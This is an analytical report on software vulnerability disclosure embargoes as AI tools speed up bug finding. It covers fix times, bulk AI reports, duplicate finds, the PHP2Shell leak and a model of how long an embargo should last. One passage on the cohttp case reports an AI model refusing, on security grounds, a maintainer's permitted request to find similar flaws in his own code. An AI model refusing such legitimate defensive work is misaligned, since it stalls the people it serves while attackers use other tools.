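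Searchers are also finding flaws in larger programs. In *x.js*, Afonso, Madeira Pereira and colleagues (2026) studied four classes of flaw in JavaScript packages and found that the median vulnerable package had about 250 lines of code in 2021–2022 and 6,100 in 2026. The number of CVE records was still rising in October, and Lbath and colleagues see no sign that bugs are running out in the code they could date.

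### Fix times have held steady

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, tells vendors about flaws that researchers have found and gives the vendors 120 days to produce a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the yearly median wait stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter has a median of 148 days, the highest on record, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

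The yearly medians are all just below the deadline, which suggests that many vendors time their fixes to meet it. If so, shorter deadlines such as Project Zero's new ones might speed up fixes. Chrome's median for outside reports was 50 days in 2020–2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system took 16 to 26 days. The Zero Day Initiative sample has no advisories that credit an AI system, so it can't show whether other vendors also fix bugs found by AI faster.

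These medians leave out reports that vendors have not fixed. For example, a vendor that receives 50 reports a month and fixes each one after 100 days has a median of 100 days. If reports rise to 500 a month and the vendor still fixes only 50, each after 100 days, the median stays the same while the backlog grows by 450 reports a month.

### Whether attacks now come before the patch

The time from publication to attack has not shortened noticeably either. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that CISA added to its catalogue of exploited flaws no more than 90 days after their CVE records appeared. The median delay from record to listing has been 2 to 5 days in every year since 2022. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day the record appeared, and that share shows no trend. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record, slightly later than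 the median of 1 to 2 days in 2020–2025.

The security firm Mandiant's figures, cited by Lbath and colleagues, are very different. Its average time from patch to first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning the first observed attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

Both sets of figures can be right. Mandiant reports a mean, and a few attacks that start long before a patch can pull a mean below zero. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after each is patched, and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, but the median is +3 days.

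The dates also differ. CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be well after the first attack. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used the earliest date of known exploitation from CISA's catalogue and a larger catalogue kept by the security firm VulnCheck. The study includes 1,624 exploited flaws that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, and attackers were already using about 43% of them when they became public. That is well above CISA's 24% to 30%, and the choice of date probably explains much of the gap.

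Mandiant's figure fell most steeply before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, so AI can't have caused that drop. Its estimate of −7 days is for 2025, which was also before the surge in CVE records.

Attacks that begin before publication matter most for embargoes. Their steady share in CISA's catalogue is mildly reassuring, but the records fit both explanations that Lbath and colleagues offer. Defenders may be coping with the extra finds, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that the catalogues capture.

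### Why some programmes get most of their reports fixed

The share of reports that maintainers fix varies far more than the fix time does. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes:

| Programme | How it reports flaws | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Small, curated batches | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Small, curated batches | 376 | 93% |
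| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service | Through the developers' own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Small, curated batches | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel | In bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme | In bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW, an AI system, on a bounty platform | In bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
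| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

The syzbot figures cover 2019 to 2023, so bulk reporting caused trouble before AI joined the search. Several differences between the programmes could explain the gap. A small programme can choose serious flaws, confirm each one and follow up with the maintainers. Anthropic warns that its direct reports may include false positives, which maintainers have no reason to fix. Many of the bulk reports are also recent, while maintainers have had years to work through most of Project Zero's.

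The backlog of unpatched flaws in Anthropic's public tally is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a late May 2026 post to a security mailing list, relayed Anthropic's count of 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of them patched. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

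Other flaws have been found but not yet reported. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest may be duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that limited capacity is delaying reports of many confirmed bugs. An embargo usually starts when a flaw is reported, so it doesn't include this delay, during which an attacker can find the same flaw.

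### What happened when 13 firms got a better search tool

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and Microsoft. IBM joined in May. Mosk compared these 13 organizations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic already barred from its models, over the six months on either side of the launch. Mosk assumed that, without the project, the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate.

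The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Flaws credited to the Glasswing firms' own staff rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month. Mosk found a smaller rise of about 40%, with weaker statistical support, in a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms. That comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. Both comparisons point to an increase, but its size is less certain.

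The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22 at the Glasswing firms. A vendor that finds its own flaw may wait to reserve an identifier until the fix is ready, so the drop does not necessarily mean that flaws were kept secret for less time. Fix times for reports from the Zero Day Initiative are better evidence. They did not get longer, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

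Mosk's measures also leave out unfixed flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms.

The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws did not change detectably, so the share fell because the firms published many more flaws that attackers were not using.

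The number of zero-days attackers hold indirectly measures how much defenders' finds overlap with theirs. If attackers already held many of the flaws that Mythos found, fixing those flaws should reduce zero-day attacks on these firms' products. Mosk found no reduction. However, before the launch, attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used in those six months, and there were only about four a month, so even a large drop would have been hard to detect.

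Competition from the model seems to have affected researchers outside the Glasswing firms. Those who had worked only on the firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they didn't have to compete with the model. Collisions could also explain some of the drop, because a researcher who reports a flaw that the vendor's staff has already found may get no credit. The data include credits but not attempts, so they can't separate these explanations. Meanwhile, newcomers arrived, and total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

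### Search costs and the delay before attackers catch up

More people can search for vulnerabilities because searching has become cheap. Lbath and colleagues chart the cost of a validated finding, meaning a confirmed flaw. They expect the cost to keep falling, but more slowly, by a factor of 4.7 a year. At that rate, a finding that costs $1,000 today would cost about $210 in a year and $45 in two.

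Some searches already cost very little. The security researcher noperator built a tool that reproduced the discovery of a known flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server for about $3 per run. *System Over Model*, by AISLE, which sells AI vulnerability scanning, describes scanning a thousand source files in ten minutes on a laptop with one of OpenAI's smallest models. Neither figure is the full cost of finding a new flaw, which includes failed searches and sorting real flaws from false alarms.

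Attackers can run the same searches, but developers restrict some of the best models and may block hostile requests on others. Models with downloadable weights avoid both obstacles, because anyone can run them privately. Estimates of how far they trail closed models vary with the measure:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| US government assessment of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
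| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| First documented unaided finds in real software, with most results valid | About 10 months |
| The same, with expert-level accuracy | About 14 months |

The last two are upper limits, because someone may have used a model successfully before anyone wrote about it. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 14%.

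Although a 90-day embargo is shorter than any of these delays, it may not end before attackers can find what a restricted model found. The delay starts when the restricted model becomes available, but the embargo starts only when someone reports a flaw. If a vendor receives the report three months after the model's release, an open model could catch up within weeks of the report.

Slow fixes make the problem worse. Anthropic had reported more than twice as many flaws by late May as maintainers had patched, out of all its reports, by November. Many of the early reports must therefore still have been open when GLM 5.3 came out in August. Maintainers get no head start on some flaws, since all ten cheap models in AISLE's experiment found the same 21 of the 95 test flaws.

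### Duplicate reports since 2025

More searchers, similar tools and a growing backlog should all produce more duplicate reports. Maintainers do describe an increase, but few have counted it.

The closest thing to a collision rate comes from Samba, free software for sharing files with Windows computers. In May 2026, Samba developer Bagnall estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" had more than one report. That is about three times the 10.8% in Chrome's records for 2009–2017, but the estimate is rough and for a different kind of software. It also has no stated period, so it can't be converted into a 90-day rate.

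Bagnall added that the invalid reports had so far all been different, so at Samba a second report of the same flaw is a sign that it is real. But in Snyk's experiment, every model run produced the same false alarm.

The Linux kernel's figure of about one duplicate a day is closer to a count, but it covers only one week in May and does not show what share of reports were duplicates. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, described independent groups that had used AI models to find the same flaw and reported it during the embargo. This is direct evidence of collisions, but Lang gave no number.

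The security team for the programming language PHP published 15 CVE records and closed 106 reports between July 1 and mid-October 2026, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). The 106 include duplicates, reports that did not describe a vulnerability and reports that the team could not reproduce, but the published counts do not list duplicates separately. Three parties reported one PHP flaw, PHP2Shell, within six weeks.

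Bounty programmes should have the best records of duplicates, since they have to decide whom to pay. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that in a bounty programme for the website software WordPress, the share of reports whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% by spring 2026. Finders have quickly adopted similar tools, which should make their finds overlap more, but these figures do not measure the overlap.

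The most striking account of duplicate bounty reports is an anecdote. In late April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported that a shopping site accepted forged payment confirmations, which let a buyer get a $5,000 item for free. The company replied that ten people had already reported the flaw since March. Eleven reports in about six weeks may not be typical, because people tend to retell remarkable cases and this flaw was easy to exploit. Anand did not name the company, so others cannot check the count.

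AI developers' own tallies contain several kinds of duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell from October to November, mainly because many findings Anthropic had reported duplicated its other findings. Anthropic's searches had found the same flaws repeatedly, which is consistent with the experiments that ran one model several times, but these duplicates are not collisions between independent parties. Anthropic also counts a flaw as a true positive even if someone else has already reported it, so its 94.2% rate of valid findings does not show how many were new.

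VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger and found several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found these flaws themselves, or another researcher may have reported them first. In one confirmed case, AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases show that AI developers sometimes find the same flaws as other searchers, but they are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

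Some duplicates never reach maintainers. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits remove duplicates before submitting reports. This saves maintainers work, but it means their records will understate how often searches find the same flaw.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 measurements with reports from 2025 or 2026. The browser records that Atefi and colleagues studied end in September 2022, and Lbath and colleagues still cite RAND's 5.7% when discussing how rare rediscovery is. A new count seems feasible for Chrome, whose public tracker they already used to measure fix times. Researchers would need to check that each duplicate came from a different party, as the Harvard team learned, and allow for Chrome's faster fixes, which leave less time for a second report.

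## Cases in which an embargo met a rediscovery or a leak

Counts of duplicate reports show how often two parties find the same flaw. The details of individual embargoes show more about how a secret gets out before users are protected, which the counts don't record.

### Two cases from before AI search

In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. The flaw affected many vendors' DNS software and could let an attacker send people to the wrong addresses. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, helped Kaminsky gather the people who had to coordinate the fix. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) describes the effort as the first attempt at a joint disclosure on that scale.

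The vendors released their patches together on July 8. They had written them so that working out the flaw from the code would take some skill, and Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public while users installed the patches. On July 21, another researcher published a guess, and the security firm Matasano, which already knew the details, accidentally posted an explanation that confirmed it.

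Thirteen days of secrecy after a patch was a good result. It depended on an obscure patch and on a research community that, as Moussouris notes, was still small enough to be asked politely for silence. It also depended on how slowly people analyzed patches by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that in 2026 the researcher Himanshu Anand used AI tools to build an exploit in 30 minutes for an already patched flaw in React, a popular web framework.

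Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, was independently rediscovered during its embargo. It let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys, and it had been in released versions for two years. A Google engineer reported it to the OpenSSL team on April 1. Within days, the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it too and told Finland's national cybersecurity center. The OpenSSL team learned of the second find on April 7 and released the fix that day, two days earlier than planned, because two finds so close together made waiting riskier.

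The OpenSSL flaw went unreported for two years, then two finders discovered it in quick succession. News that February and March of serious flaws in two other encryption programs may have prompted several people to examine similar code, though the timing could be chance. The OpenSSL team was also lucky that the second finder reported the flaw.

### Four ways an embargo fails

Embargoes fail in four main ways, which differ in what the outsider has to start with:

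| How the embargo fails | What the outsider starts with | What makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| True rediscovery | No information about the flaw | Many people searching with similar tools |
| Search from a hint | Word that a flaw exists, or roughly where it is | Rumors and early announcements |
| Inference from a patch | The changed code | Fixing in public, or giving some users the fix before others |
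| Leak | The details themselves | Telling more parties |

Only independent rediscovery counts as a bug collision, so a leak can break an embargo even if the collision rate is zero. Developing a fix in private stops outsiders from inferring the flaw from the patch, but it doesn't stop someone from finding the flaw by searching the same code unprompted. As vulnerability search gets easier, rediscoveries also become harder to distinguish from finds prompted by a hint, because better tools can find a flaw from a smaller hint.

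Well-known cases can't show how often an embargoed flaw is rediscovered or leaked. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, says it works through hundreds of disclosures a day. Hardly anyone writes about an embargo that ends on schedule. Some failures also stay hidden, because a group that rediscovers a flaw and uses it sparingly may never attract attention. The embargoes that make the news tend to involve severe flaws in widely used software, where many people are searching for flaws and many parties have to know about them.

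### Fixes made in public

In May 2026, Linux users faced a flaw called Dirty Frag, soon after a similar one called Copy Fail. Dirty Frag let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The kernel developers had advance notice, but the flaw became public just over a week later, before patches were widely available. Tom's Hardware says people generally assumed that attackers already had the exploits, though nobody had said so openly.

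Such an embargo can also end early without an attack. Linux developers make many fixes in public, and an outsider who reads one may recognize the flaw and publish it while distributions are still preparing their updates. Such a disclosure would explain Dirty Frag's short embargo just as well as an attack would.

A smaller project's experience suggests how little time a public fix may allow. In August 2026, the trading firm Jane Street privately passed on a report of a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. The flaw, which someone had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable, could give outsiders access to files the server was not meant to share. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what happened next from the maintainer's side.

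Before studying the proposed fix in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his AI agents to look for similar problems in the affected code. Claude Fable refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several, and his agent built a working exploit in under a minute. The refusal delayed the maintainer, but an attacker could have used DeepSeek instead.

He then proposed the fix publicly so that more people could review it, expecting the review to take a few days. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code repositories for security fixes. He released the fixed version on August 22.

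The ten-minute interval is suggestive but not conclusive. Web servers constantly receive automated requests testing for this common type of flaw, so some might have arrived that day anyway. A count of similar requests on ordinary days would strengthen the case.

His experiment with the agents is firmer evidence, though it concerns hints instead of patches. The agents knew which code to examine and what kind of mistake to look for, much like the ten cheap models in AISLE's test. Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 study in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their descriptions and one (7%) when it did not. Today's models need much less help, so the gap has probably narrowed.

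Madhavapeddy concludes that embargoes no longer give open-source projects much time, but his case supports a narrower claim that a project gives up most of its embargo when it proposes a fix in public. Keeping the fix private would have avoided that, though it would also have prevented the wider review he wanted.

### PHP2Shell: three reports of an old problem

PHP is the programming language behind some 70% of websites, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. On October 21, 2026, its developers released fixes for two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The nonprofit that employs several of those developers published its own history of the case the same day, in The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). That history and outside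 accounts give this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the problem behind one of the flaws |
| August 11, 2026 | The security firm Calif reports a way to exploit it, and OpenAI reports the same root cause |
| August 24 | The security firm Wiz reports further ways to attack it |
| September 18 | OpenAI reports more |
| October 16 | Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
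| October 17 | Someone tries to exploit the flaw on an Amazon decoy server |
| October 20, 15:00 | The flaws' CVE identifiers begin circulating online |
| October 20, 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| October 21, 14:00 | Planned time of the coordinated release |

In 2024, a developer fixing a problem found by an outside security audit noticed another in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Someone suggested that an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a way. The security team drafted several fixes, each with a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

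The fix came 71 days after the August 11 reports, within a 90-day deadline. But PHP's developers had known of the underlying problem for about two years. Users' main protection in the meantime was that nobody was known to have turned it into an attack. Automated search weakens that protection too, because a model can keep trying to exploit a bug that people had dismissed as theoretical. Other vendors may have similar bugs on record.

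Calif had started its audit on July 30 and had an exploit within 12 days. The Foundation describes OpenAI's report of the same day as independent, but Calif was working within OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, so the two searches were connected at least in their choice of target. Wiz's report, 13 days later, is better evidence that unconnected parties could find the problem.

The number of collisions depends on what counts as the same flaw. Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, said that OpenAI and Wiz had reported more ways to attack the same root cause (Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Counting by root cause gives three finders, while counting by method of attack may give no collision. The root cause is the better unit for planning an embargo, because an attacker needs only one method and the fix has to stop every method.

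Others may also have found the flaws. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits did, whereas the Foundation mentions only that the firm had been auditing PHP. Greig adds that Calif credited another researcher with the original discovery.

After the August 11 reports, the fix became the top priority for the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends. The same mistake could occur in many parts of PHP, and Dusch said missing even one instance would have been a problem. The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from a Linux distribution or a hosting company, which has to prepare its own version. The team therefore gave distributors the fix early. It also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare on rules to protect sites that had not yet updated. Nils Adermann,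 a Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were observing the embargo.

### PHP2Shell: from a hint to a leak

Chainguard was one of those vendors. According to Lorenc, one of the original researchers told the company on Friday, October 16, that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same flaw with its own tools and a leading AI model. Short (2026), in *DevOps'ish 332*, reports that the prompt was "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Chainguard received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

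Moussouris concludes that a hint to a skilled person amounts to disclosure. Judging by the prompt, embargoes may face an even greater problem. If the hint named only PHP, a very large program, Chainguard learned from it when to search but little about where. Someone who gave a similar tool the same prompt in September might have found the flaw without a hint. Still, Lorenc had a reason to stress how easy the search was, because he used that to justify releasing the fix early. One successful night is also little evidence of how often the same search would fail.

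The news became public on October 20, when the two CVE identifiers appeared on forums and social media. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* traces the leak to someone who said they had not known about the restrictions. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the posts gave the wrong release time and overstated the severity, but contained no technical details. Four days earlier, Chainguard had apparently needed no more information than the posts contained.

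The Foundation moved the release forward by one day, from October 22 to October 21. It did not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to update. Calif then published its video by mistake and deleted it, but copies spread, and the Foundation said the video had sped up other people's work on exploits.

Each new participant adds a chance of such an accident. If each party independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 4.9% with 10 parties and 39% with 100. Rediscovery increases the risk because, as Moussouris points out, every additional finder becomes another party to the embargo. Telling fewer vendors would have lowered the risk, but customers of the vendors left out would have had to wait for a fix after the flaw was public.

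### Whether attacks had begun

Chainguard published its fixed software more than six hours before the planned release. Lorenc said that by the night of October 20, several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He also cited how easily his company had found the flaw and how much information was already public. He said he notified the group immediately and made the fix available to everyone, not only customers. He apologized to PHP's maintainers for the added stress.

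Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, called the claim about exploits false. He said the vendors had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit", and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix in Chainguard's software while every other user was still waiting for it. Barnes agreed with the Foundation, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing.

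Amazon reviewed the logs of its honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send them, and found an October 17 attempt to exploit the flaw from a commercial anonymity network. According to Short, nobody knows how the sender had learned of the flaw. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaw themselves, which would be the hostile rediscovery that an embargo is supposed to beat. The evidence doesn't show which happened.

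Later attempts are easier to explain. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates its earliest request resembling an exploit to 21:57 on October 20, about two hours after Calif's video. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related activity on the company's own sensors to 08:36 the next morning, 55 minutes after Chainguard's release. The video had been circulating for half a day by then, so the timing doesn't tie the activity to Chainguard. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) also reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out.

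The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what counts as an attack. People were trying to exploit the flaw before the fix, but no published evidence shows that anyone succeeded. OffSeq's decoys can't show whether an attempt would have worked on a real target, because they imitate PHP without being vulnerable. Dusch checked several supposed exploits posted on social media and found that they worked only against specially modified software.

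Lorenc had a point that the secret was failing, since even an unsuccessful attempt can mean that an attacker knows of the flaw. But an attacker who lacks a working exploit has the most to gain from seeing the fix. With the coordinated release only hours away, Chainguard gave its own users a head start and increased the risk for users of other distributors. No published evidence links a successful attack to those six hours. CERT/CC advises that an embargo is moot once attackers are using a flaw, but this leaves unclear whether failed attempts count as use.

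Whittaker judged that the embargo had largely held, because the expected wave of mass hacking did not follow. That may be largely because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attempts multiplied soon after the patches came out. GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts by October 28, but only two had succeeded against its deliberately vulnerable servers. Both came from a single address that day, a week after the fix. The same leaks could have led to far more damage if the flaw had been easier to exploit.

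Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on October 28 that some attacks using the flaws had succeeded elsewhere, hitting targets in four countries and compromising 24 firewalls. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running unsupported versions of PHP, and an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Publication gave the owners of those systems a reason to take them offline, as companies and governments did with hundreds of websites on October 21.

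### A weakness without a quick patch

PHP's developers needed about ten weeks to prepare a fix, but a weakness in a cryptographic method can take far longer to remove because every organization that uses the method has to replace it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

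This is a case of long secrecy, but not an established collision. The companies did not say they had found the same weakness, and outsiders can't check without the names of the algorithms. Two unrelated finds would be evidence that AI has become good at this kind of mathematics, but they would not help predict how soon someone else will find either weakness.

The announcement gives other researchers a hint, because they now know that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography people rely on and that these particular weaknesses are not in the newer standards. But without any announcement, organizations would have had less reason to hurry to the newer standards, and switching protects them even if they never learn which algorithms are weak. Owners of PHP servers had no equally simple precaution that would have kept their sites running normally.

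In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but warned that no one can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Rediscovery becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts. A 10% chance in 90 days, roughly the rate in the browser records, becomes 72% over three years if the risk stays constant. Nobody has measured the rate for cryptographic weaknesses, and it may be much lower because fewer people can search for them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027, and slower organizations will depend on secrecy for longer.

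## A model of how long an embargo should last

PHP's developers took 71 days to fix PHP2Shell after the August reports. Whether that was too long to withhold the flaw from users depends on two risks. An attacker might have found it during the wait, but publishing sooner would have revealed it to every attacker. A simple calculation can weigh these risks, though only as an illustration, because nobody has measured several of its inputs.

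### Days in an attacker's hands

Let *F* be the fix time in days and *r* the daily hostile rediscovery rate. An attacker who finds the flaw on day *t* holds an unfixed flaw for *F* − *t* days. If no attacker finds it before the fix, the count is zero. With a constant *r*, the average is

*E* = *F* − (1 − e^(−*rF*)) / *r*

When *rF* is small, this is about *rF*²/2, because the chance of a hostile find is about *rF* and the find comes on average halfway through the embargo, which leaves the attacker *F*/2 days.

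RAND's 5.7% a year can stand in for the unknown hostile rate, although it counts finds that became public. It gives these expected days:

| Hostile rediscovery rate | 90-day fix | 30-day fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Ten times as high | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| A hundred times as high | 42 | 6.2 |

These are averages over all flaws, most of which no attacker finds during the embargo. At the lowest rate, attackers find about one flaw in 70 during a 90-day embargo and then know about it for about 45 days before disclosure.

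Exposure grows with the square of the fix time, so cutting fix time by a factor of about √*k* offsets a *k*-fold rise in the rate. A vendor that took 90 days to fix a bug would need to do it in about 28 after a tenfold rise and 9 after a hundredfold rise. By Lbath and colleagues' count, Chrome already fixes reports that name an AI system in 16 to 26 days, but few vendors are that fast.

The square-root rule understates how much fix time must fall if rediscoveries bunch soon after the first find, as they do in browser records. On the curve Atefi and colleagues fitted to Chromium, the chance that someone else has found a flaw by day *t* grows roughly as *t*^0.3. Exposure then grows as *F*^1.3 instead of *F*², and offsetting a tenfold rise requires cutting fix time by a factor of nearly six, from 90 days to 15.

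Early bunching also gives second finders more time with the bug. Chrome's collision rate of 9.5% in three months implies about 4.4 days of exposure if rediscoveries arrive at a constant rate, but 6.6 days if they follow the bunched curve. Both figures include all second finders, friendly or hostile.

An attacker may also have had the flaw before the researcher found it. Google (2015) argued that advanced attackers often already know of the flaws its researchers find in major products, because attackers invest considerably more in the search. Such an attacker holds the flaw for the whole fix time. If attackers already had 5% of reported flaws, an invented figure, this would add 4.5 days to the average exposure for a 90-day fix, seven times the exposure from rediscovery at the lowest rate. Halving the fix time would halve this added exposure and cut the exposure from rediscovery to a quarter.

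The count should start when the first finder discovers the flaw, because a delay in reporting it also gives attackers time. If the finder takes 60 days to report the flaw and the vendor then takes 90 to fix it, the expected exposure at the lowest rate is 1.8 days, compared with 0.65 if the finder had reported it immediately.

### Publishing before there is a fix

So far the secret has lasted until the fix. Suppose instead that a finder publishes on day 30 and the vendor still needs until day 90. Every attacker can then know of the flaw for 60 days. On some of those days, though, an attacker would have had it anyway, so publication adds fewer than 60. For a deadline of *D* days, the number added is

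(e^(−*rD*) − e^(−*rF*)) / *r*

A higher rate therefore makes early publication less costly, because it tells attackers less that they don't already know. The table compares this cost with the gain when a 30-day deadline persuades a vendor to finish by day 30 instead of day 90:

| Hostile rediscovery rate | Days saved if the vendor finishes by day 30 | Days added if it still takes 90 | Share of flaws it must fix by day 30 to break even |
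|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.6 | 59.4 | 99% |
| Ten times as high | 5.5 | 54.5 | 91% |
| A hundred times as high | 36.2 | 23.8 | 40% |

At the lowest rate, one missed deadline cancels the benefit of about a hundred that vendors meet. At the highest rate, the deadline reduces exposure even if vendors miss it more than half the time.

A flaw usually does more harm per day when everyone knows of it than when one attacker secretly does, since attacks can multiply once it is public. The table counts both kinds of day as equally harmful. If a public day did ten times as much harm, the break-even share at the highest rate would rise from 40% to 94%.

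Publication can also reduce harm, because users may be able to protect themselves once they know about the flaw. Suppose that publication brings ten times as many attacks but lets 97% of users turn off the affected feature. A public day then does 30% as much harm as a day of secret attacks. At the highest rediscovery rate, an attacker would have held the flaw on 60% of the days between day 30 and day 90, so publishing reduces harm even without a fix. At ten times RAND's rate, the attacker would have held it on only 9% of those days, so publishing does more harm than keeping the flaw secret.

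A deadline that neither speeds up the fix nor gives users a way to protect themselves only adds exposure.

### Deadlines in economic models

The calculation treats the vendor's fix time as given. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) let the fix time depend on the deadline. In their model, a public body sets the protected period before disclosure, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically releases it later than would be best for society, because users bear much of the damage from attacks. The public body can therefore reduce the harm to society by shortening the period to hurry the vendor, although the best deadline is neither immediate nor unlimited.

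Arora and colleagues also considered workarounds, which let some users protect themselves without a patch and so give the public body more reason to shorten the period. But workarounds can increase the total harm, because earlier publication exposes the users who can't apply them. In the example above, the 3% who can't turn off the feature would be exposed so that the other 97% could protect themselves sooner.

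*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) found that the best disclosure policy depends on the risk before and after disclosure, the costs to users and the vendor's incentive to write a patch. When a flaw affects several vendors, there may be no deadline that gets all of them to release a patch. If there is such a deadline, the best one lies between the deadlines that would suit each vendor alone, so a coordinator does not have to wait for the slowest vendor.

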